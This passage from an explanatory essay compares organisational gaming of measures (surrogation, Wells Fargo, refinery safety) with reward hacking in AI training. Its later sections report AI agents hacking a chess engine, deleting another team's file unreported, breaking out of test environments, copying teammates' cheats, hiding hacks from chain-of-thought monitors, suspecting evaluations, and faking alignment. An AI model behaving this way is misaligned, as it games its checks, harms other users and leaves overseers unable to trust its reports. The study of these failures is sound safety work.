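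In a later experiment, reported in *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, Akinyele (2019) asked 80 people recruited online to each act as the manager of a city's water treatment plant and choose one of nine cheaper ways of treating the water. All nine kept water quality within the acceptable range, but the options that saved more money lowered it more. Half of the participants were paid a fixed sum, and the other half were paid 20% of the savings.

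On a scale from 1 to 9, where higher options saved more, participants chose 4.56 on average with fixed pay and 6.98 with performance pay, a large gap of about one standard deviation. Akinyele also told half the participants that the city council was rigid about savings and the other half that it was flexible. This changed the average choice little (6.03 against 5.58), and chance could easily explain the difference.

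But participants on performance pay earned more by choosing a higher option. Someone who picked option 8 may have understood that the water would be worse and taken the money anyway, which is gaming. Akinyele used the choice to measure what participants had in mind, but a bonus can affect what people choose without affecting what they have in mind.

Self-interest is not the only cause, however. *Surrogation* reports that the mere presence of a measure led managers to treat it as the goal, even when their pay did not depend on it. If that holds outside the laboratory, removing a bonus will reduce the problem but not end it.

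Two ways of reducing surrogation have some experimental support. In *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler found that people who had helped to select a strategy were less likely to confuse it with its measures. Joining the discussion without a say in the choice did not necessarily help, according to Akinyele. Strategic Finance's *Let me explain!* reports that when Jeremiah Bentley had people explain their decisions in writing, they distorted their work less to suit the measure and were less likely to mistake the measure for reality.

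Both remedies make people think about what the number stands for. A brain-scanning experiment, *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives*, found that slower responses and greater brain activity were associated with less surrogation. This doesn't establish cause, but it fits the idea that keeping the goal in mind takes effort. Surrogation is probably a harder habit to break for a bank executive who has promoted the same ratio for decades than for someone making one decision about an imaginary water plant.

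### Looking for trouble in advance

Some failures are easier to prevent at the design stage. Manheim advises designers to ask why a measure correlates with the goal before they reward it. For example, a teacher may notice that pupils who ask questions learn more, and start giving marks for questions. But curiosity had produced both the questions and the learning, so pupils will ask pointless questions to earn marks. Designers should also imagine how they would cheat if the measure applied to them, and set dates for reviewing it.

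Organizations can overcorrect when they try to fix a narrow measure. Paying teachers by classroom hours discourages them from preparing lessons, but adding separate rules for preparation, marking and meetings would stop teachers from judging which of these their pupils most need.

Manheim also suggests rewarding people for reaching an adequate standard instead of for the highest possible score, which removes the reason to push the measure to extremes. The standard can still become a target, however. When regulators capped airline crews' working hours, airlines began to schedule crews as close to the cap as they could, so some crews may now work longer than they did before the cap.

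### Paired measures

A paired measure counts some of the work that the first measure leaves out. The nursery's owner could record how many plants die as well as how many she sells, much as Medicare added a penalty for readmissions to a payment system that rewarded short stays. Even a crude second measure may help. If reading and arithmetic each make up half of a school's score, science and art don't count towards it. Manheim argues that recording the time spent on art would make a head teacher less likely to cut it completely.

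The best experimental evidence is Choi, Hecht and Tayler's finding that people paid on several measures were less prone to surrogation. Majka and El-Mhamdi also suggest that combining several measures of one goal could make the result more robust, though they leave the proof to future work. In the basic model of selection, for example, a score of 3 implied an expected goal value of only 0.6 when the error had four times the variance of the goal. Averaging four such measures with independent errors cuts the error variance to a quarter and raises the expected goal value of a candidate who averages 3 to 1.5.

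That gain depends on the errors being independent. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the expected value is only about 0.86, and if all four errors are identical, it is 0.6 again. Cheating tends to make errors correlated. Manheim points out that testing pupils in more subjects takes up teaching time and achieves nothing if they cheat in all of them. Wells Fargo had two paired measures, and its bankers defeated one with false phone numbers and the other with their own money. A good second measure therefore needs a different source of data, preferably one that the people under pressure cannot influence.

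### Tests that people cannot prepare for

A worker who doesn't know which parts of a job an inspector will check cannot safely neglect any of them. If the inspector always checks the same two parts of a ten-part job, the worker can ignore the other eight. If the inspector instead picks two parts at random, a worker who neglects one part has a 20% chance of being caught, and one who neglects five has a 78% chance. Random checks therefore deter wholesale neglect well, but they deter a single omission poorly unless the penalty is at least five times what the omission saves.

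Manheim describes several ways to create this uncertainty. An organisation can keep the measure secret, set the weights of its parts at random, or choose some of them after the work is done. The argument is sound, but Manheim reports no field trial.

The cases provide evidence that such tests can detect a problem. On-road measurements exposed Volkswagen, and volunteers who bought blood tests as ordinary customers found discrepancies at Theranos. Neither example shows how much cheating an unpredictable test prevents, because the companies did not expect to be tested this way.

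Secrecy also becomes less effective over time, because employees see who gets rewarded and work out why. Manheim therefore thinks a hidden measure works best when an organisation uses it once and replaces it, as schools do with exam papers. Unpredictable rewards can also seem unfair, and people who cannot tell what counts may stop trying, so a secret measure motivates staff only if they already understand the real goal.

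### Separating the examiner from the reward

People who gain from a figure can change it if they also record it. An independent examiner removes that opportunity. In England, a separate survey of patients gave officials reason to doubt the A&E times that hospitals reported. Manheim similarly suggests that when an organisation settles its measures after the event, somebody with no stake in the result should choose them.

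Independent checks protect the accuracy of the record more than they protect the conduct behind it. Outsiders graded Theranos's proficiency tests, but staff reportedly got around this by running the samples on better machines. Outsiders also know less about the work. The FAA relied on Boeing to understand MCAS, and the Boeing employees who represented the agency knew more, but their careers were at the company.

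An examiner with no stake in the results can acquire one later. Manheim warns that officials may leak details of a test to the people taking it if their reputations depend on the results. A ministry that has promised shorter waits also has a stake in the results, so it is a poor judge of whether waits have fallen.

### Using a measure to ask questions

A manager can also treat a bad figure as a reason to investigate, without paying anyone for a good one. Staff then have less to gain from inflating the figure, and a conversation can reveal what it leaves out. Manheim compares this use to a strange noise from a car engine, which rarely identifies the fault but gives the driver a reason to look for one.

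In a field experiment in 224 shops of a retail chain, Manthei, Sliwka and Vogelsang (2021, *Talking about Performance or Paying for it?*) gave some managers a bonus for profits above a threshold. Others had to report in regular meetings what they had done to raise profits. The meetings raised profits by about 7%, while the bonus had no significant effect.

Profit is close to a retail chain's real goal, so the experiment shows that discussion can improve results more than payment does, but not that discussion keeps a poor measure tied to its goal. A manager who has to defend a figure every month is also under pressure, and might learn to present it well.

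Measures meant for inquiry also tend to turn into targets. Manheim gives the example of a UK phonics check that specialists developed to find young pupils at risk of reading difficulties. Officials soon used it to judge teachers and schools. American insurers similarly made payment depend on psychiatric diagnoses. If an insurer covers treatment for panic disorder but not for general anxiety, a sympathetic doctor may be tempted to record panic disorder.

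The opposite danger is that nobody acts on the results, as happened with BP's leak counts and staff surveys. A measure with no reward attached depends on somebody who wants to know the truth and has the authority to act on it.

### When the real outcome is too rare to check

Every remedy discussed so far assumes that someone can eventually compare the measure with the real goal. A bank can find out within months whether customers use their accounts, but when the goal is to prevent disasters, the comparison may take longer than anyone's career.

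Suppose a safe refinery has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a major explosion each year, and a dangerous one has a 1 in 100 chance. The safe refinery will get through a decade without an explosion 99% of the time, and the dangerous one about 90% of the time. If an inspector starts out thinking a refinery is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, ten years without an explosion should raise the probability that it is safe from 50% to just 52%. A single refinery would have to run for about 3,000 years without an explosion before the inspector could be 95% confident that its yearly risk is below 1 in 1,000. A group of 150 identical refineries could provide the same evidence in 20 years, but no two refineries are identical, and each changes as it ages.

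The same shortage of accidents makes it hard to test a warning sign. Suppose an indicator flags 50 of 100 refineries, and each flagged refinery has a 1 in 100 chance of an explosion each year, against 1 in 1,000 for the others. Over a decade the flagged group should have about five explosions and the other group perhaps one or none, a visible difference. If the flagged refineries have only double the risk, 2 in 1,000, the expected numbers are 1 and 0.5, which are too close to tell the indicator from a useless one. Process-safety indicators such as leak counts are hard to test for the same reason.

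Manheim notes that when the final outcome arrives too late to record, its relation to any earlier measure may remain unknown. Engineers then have to rely on their understanding of causes. They know that an overfilled tower can spill flammable liquid, regardless of accident statistics, and they can test its alarm without waiting for an accident. This knowledge covers only the causes of disaster that somebody has thought of.

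The rarity of disasters also weakens any bonus for avoiding them. Suppose a refinery manager receives £50,000 for each year without an explosion. Cutting maintenance raises the yearly risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, which lowers the expected bonus by only £450. A manager who thinks only of pay will make the cut if it adds more than £450 to a bonus for controlling costs. A safety bonus strong enough to matter would therefore have to depend on precautions such as inspections. It is easy to count inspections but hard to measure how carefully the inspector looked, so the employer faces the nursery owner's problem again.

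## The comparison with AI training and testing

Like the nursery's owner, a company that trains an AI model can reward only what it can measure. In *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, Thomas and Uminsky (2020) argued that measures fail in AI in ways similar to their failures in ordinary organisations. Their cases include Wells Fargo's cross-selling, waiting times in English A&E departments, and American schools where teachers altered pupils' test scores. Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to improve a chosen score, so that score is a target from the start. A bank, by contrast, can count products per household without rewarding anyone for them. Thomas and Uminsky therefore expected AI to worsen the familiar harms of targets.

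Most of their AI examples involve people and software together. In one, researchers looked for the entries in medical records that best predicted a stroke. Accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies ranked high, though none is a plausible cause. The records showed only who had been diagnosed with a stroke, so the model had largely learned to pick out people who often see a doctor. In another, essay-marking software gave good marks to computer-generated gibberish because it contained sophisticated words. UnitedHealth's use of nH Predict belongs with these examples because managers turned the tool's forecast into a target.

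Thomas and Uminsky sometimes simplify the industry cases. They write that Wells Fargo employees opened 3.5 million fraudulent accounts, but the bank's figure was for *potentially* unauthorised ones. They also use the A&E limit as an example of gaming, although Gruber's team had estimated a year earlier that it saved lives. Finding out how often an AI model will game its score takes experiments on models, however accurately the industry cases are described.

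The closest parallel in AI is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. Thomas and Uminsky mention it only briefly, citing a Go-playing program that learned to pass forever.

### How a reward trains a model

Developers usually train a language model first to predict text and then to do tasks. In the second stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times and a program scores each attempt. The training procedure then changes the model's parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

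For a coding task, the score may be the number of automated tests that the code passes. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes the common solution for tasks without such tests. People choose between pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their choices, and its predictions supply the reward. The reward then measures what people approve of when they read an answer, and an appealing answer can be wrong.

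Suppose a developer wants a program that can sort any list of numbers, and tests it on three lists. A program that recognises those three lists and prints stored answers passes every test but can't sort anything else. Now suppose an AI model makes 100 attempts at a harder problem, and two solve it while six just store the answers. All eight earn full reward, so three quarters of the attempts that training reinforces are cheats. The M = G + error model covers one round of selection, but training repeats selection many times, and each round starts from what the last one reinforced.

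### How often agents cheat

Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, describes a 2025 experiment in which Palisade Research told models to win at chess against an engine they could not beat. OpenAI's o3 won no games fairly. In 88% of its runs it hacked the game's software, for instance by editing the file that stored the board. An earlier model, o1-preview, tried to hack in 36% of 123 runs. The models could win only by cheating, much as many Wells Fargo bankers could meet their sales plans only that way, so these rates are weak evidence of how often models cheat in ordinary work.

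The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, is more informative because it uses ordinary tasks. It reports the share of runs in which an agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan had tested 20 models. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives further results, including the two highest rates below.

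| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

An average over 25 scenarios doesn't show how a model's cheating is spread among them. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, about the same as one that cheated occasionally in all of them. Gray Swan also counts other behavior as cheating, not only tampering with a score. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a file store shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting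 the deletion. The agent met its target in a way that harmed others, as some hospitals did when they kept patients waiting in ambulances.

The range from 0.8% to 62.8% shows that training on a score does not have to produce heavy cheating. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, reached a similar view from its own tests of hacking skill. In these tests, a model must break into a simulated computer system to find a hidden string of characters, while following rules that limit what it may do. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model sometimes tried to cheat, but more capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than others. AISI concluded that how developers train a model has a large effect on cheating.

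Some of the cheating went beyond the test itself. On a task that AISI had accidentally made impossible, a model that kept trying to cheat ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. In July 2026, according to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

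Cheating can also spread between agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, based on six leading models, that could see a shared record of their teammates' work. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. The habit carried over to new problems. With an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one.

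Vaid had told the agents in the first round that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and some may have taken this as permission to cheat. Wells Fargo's staff received similarly mixed signals, but they also feared for their jobs, whereas the agents copied a cheat after just seeing it.

### A penalty that made cheating quieter

Many models write out their reasoning, called a "chain of thought" (CoT), before they act, so a second model can monitor it for signs of cheating. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, found that monitoring this reasoning could be far more effective than monitoring actions alone, and that the monitor could be a weaker model than the agent. When OpenAI made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, the agents became more capable and better behaved, as long as the optimisation was light.

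Google later found a case in which pressure on the reasoning backfired. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which the company accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the run, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

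If those features are a fair guide to the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end of the run for every 100 at the start. About 11 of the first 100 were silent, compared with 46 of the 126. The number the model mentioned fell only from 89 to 80, so the 61% drop in vocabulary greatly overstates even the decline in open hacking. This is a case of detachment, because judging the run by its vocabulary would have shown a large improvement while the model's conduct got worse.

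In a comparable run without visible reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start. That supports Google's view that the penalty caused the silence, though the run was small and did not contribute to any model Google released. The penalty weakened a check, as false phone numbers had weakened Wells Fargo's customer surveys, but in this case nobody intended that effect.

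### Suspecting a test and behaving differently

Volkswagen's software recognised a laboratory test and then changed how the engine ran. Much of the evidence about AI models concerns only recognition. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in one set of AISI tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The figure measures how often the model suspected a test, and a model can suspect a test without behaving differently.

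The figure also means little without knowing how often the model suspects a test in real use. If it suspected a test in 90% of its everyday tasks as well, its suspicion would hardly distinguish tests from real use. If the everyday rate were 5%, the model would be good at detecting tests. A model that can tell when nobody is testing it is more dangerous than one that always suspects a test and behaves well whenever it does. The second model would be as harmless as a Volkswagen that never left its clean mode.

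A researcher could test whether suspicion changes behaviour by giving a model two versions of the same task, one that looks like a test and one that looks real. The researcher would need to confirm that the model's suspicion differs between the versions, then compare what it does in each. Suspicion is difficult to measure. *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, a study of Google's models, used an automated judge to determine how often a model was aware of being evaluated. A judge that reads what a model writes can miss awareness the model does not express.

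AISI's results on cheating do not fit the simplest version of the Volkswagen parallel, in which a model follows the rules when it recognises a test. A search for a hidden string in a simulated system is fairly obviously an exercise, yet every model broke the rules some of the time. Suspecting a test might even make a model behave worse, if it assumes that nothing it breaks in a simulation matters.

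### What the proofs assume

Experiments can test only existing models. Marklund and colleagues instead use mathematics to ask what a far more capable agent would do with a flawed objective. They imagine a designer with preferences about how the world turns out, and an agent that maximises a proxy for those preferences.

Marklund and colleagues compare two agents that know nothing about what the designer wants. The first also knows nothing about the world, so it effectively acts at random. If it controlled a humanoid robot, the robot would fall over and lie there, which is useless but does little harm. The second understands the world very well and would rearrange it to suit an arbitrary goal, with much worse results. They set a threshold between the values of these two outcomes and call anything below it catastrophic.

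They prove that, under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe in pursuit of almost any fixed objective that depends only on outcomes. The exception is an objective that contains an impractically large number of bits of information about the designer's preferences. A yes-or-no answer supplies at most one bit, so a million answers supply at most a million bits. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results.

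The proof needs several assumptions:

- The agent finds the plan that maximises the proxy exactly, given what it knows about its environment.
- The objective stays fixed, and the designer does not tailor it to the environment in which the agent will work. This rules out watching the agent find a loophole and then closing it, as European regulators tried to do after the Volkswagen scandal.
- The objective judges outcomes alone. An agent trained to imitate what people do falls outside the proof.
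- Skilled pursuit of an arbitrary goal is far worse than random action. As in Neth's model, there has to be something to lose.

The second assumption is the easiest to dispute. Marklund and colleagues accept that most known examples of reward hacking are harmless and that developers can usually fix them by changing the objective. Their result matters most if an agent could do irreversible damage before anyone noticed the loophole.

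Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, question whether training produces a model that maximises its objective at all. They divide the gap between a trained model's performance on the objective and the best possible performance into three parts:

Gap = optimisation error + estimation error + approximation error

Optimisation error arises because training stops before it finds the best parameters. Estimation error arises because developers train on a limited sample of the situations the model will meet. Approximation error arises because a network of limited size cannot represent every possible solution. None of these errors can be negative, and in practice all three are above zero. Estimation error has the most serious effect because it changes what the model learns to do. A network trained on photographs of insects in the wild may learn to detect the leaves around them,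 and then fail to recognise an insect on a bare table.

This adds a second gap to the one between the objective and what people want. But it also weakens the case for applying Marklund's proof to today's models, because a model with these errors is not a perfect maximiser.

Maier and colleagues conclude that developers need to limit optimisation because they cannot tell in advance when more of it will start to do harm. Their argument draws on theorems, including earlier results on Goodhart's law, but is not itself a theorem. Those earlier results include benign cases, in which stricter selection keeps helping. Maier and colleagues think real systems are unlikely to meet the conditions for these cases, and that a developer who cannot mathematically describe the gap between the measured target and the real goal cannot rule out the harmful case. This is a good reason for caution, but it does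 not show that the harmful case is the usual one.

Thomas and Uminsky mention one possible limit, a "quantilizer". It chooses at random among actions, favouring those with higher scores, instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. This resembles Manheim's advice to reward an adequate standard rather than the best possible score. A quantilizer gives up some value, and it is safe only if the range of actions it draws from is safe.

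### Where the comparison breaks down

Training can produce a model that cheats without anyone proposing it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers knew they were building software to cheat emissions tests. Wells Fargo is the closest human parallel, but the bankers who cheated there still decided to do so.

The effects can also spread further than they would in a bank. Hubinger (2025) reports an experiment in which Anthropic and Redwood Research gave a model knowledge of cheating strategies, then trained it on some of Anthropic's real coding tasks. The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. But it also began to feign agreement with its trainers' aims, cooperate with malicious users and attempt sabotage, including sabotage of the experiment's own code. The researchers had supplied the knowledge of cheating, so the result doesn't show how often this would happen if they hadn't.

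It is also hard to tell whether a model is gaming its measure or has mistaken the measure for the goal. AISI calls the behaviour cheating without implying an intention to deceive. When AISI asked models about their behaviour, they described it as wrong less than half the time, and some may have misunderstood the rules. The case of the school contractors in Texarkana raises the same doubt. A court could have questioned the contractors and read their letters, but a model's account of itself is weaker evidence, since AISI found that models did not reliably admit to cheating.

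In other ways models are much easier to study than companies. Nobody can rerun Wells Fargo's history without its sales goals, but Vaid could repeat an experiment and change only the label on a cheat. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in coding tasks so that a program can detect when a model takes one. An investigator at a bank could rarely pinpoint where a habit began, whereas the study of Gemini traced the models' safety behaviour largely to supervised fine-tuning, a stage of training in which a model learns from example answers.

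Repetition also makes the risk of rare disasters easier to estimate. It would take about 3,000 years without an explosion to show that a refinery's yearly risk is low, but only 3,000 runs without a failure to show that a model's risk per task is equally low. Vaid ran more than 20,000 agents for one paper. This works only if the test tasks resemble real ones and the model behaves the same way in both, so a model that could recognise tests would undermine it.

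The law, however, is less of a deterrent to a model than to a person. The prison sentences at Volkswagen may deter other engineers, but a model has no money or freedom to lose. The closest substitute is a penalty during training, and Google's run shows that a poorly designed penalty can leave misconduct hidden instead of preventing it.

Investigators also cannot count on a model to expose misconduct, as Erika Cheung did when she testified about Theranos's laboratory. Agents in Vaid's experiments often copied a cheat they had seen. People outside the system therefore have to look for misconduct. METR, which tests AI models, keeps a public catalogue called *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. It lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, and in 25 of them the agents both exceeded the task and used some form of deception.

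Penalties and whistle-blowers can still influence the companies that build the models, so the industrial cases are a closer match for those companies. A developer that wants a low cheating rate on Gray Swan's tracker is much like a carmaker before a laboratory test. It could train its model to behave well in general, or only in situations that resemble the tracker's scenarios. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to stop them entering the training data, which makes this narrower training harder. If a developer did it anyway, its employees could report it, as staff at Theranos and Boeing gave evidence about their companies.
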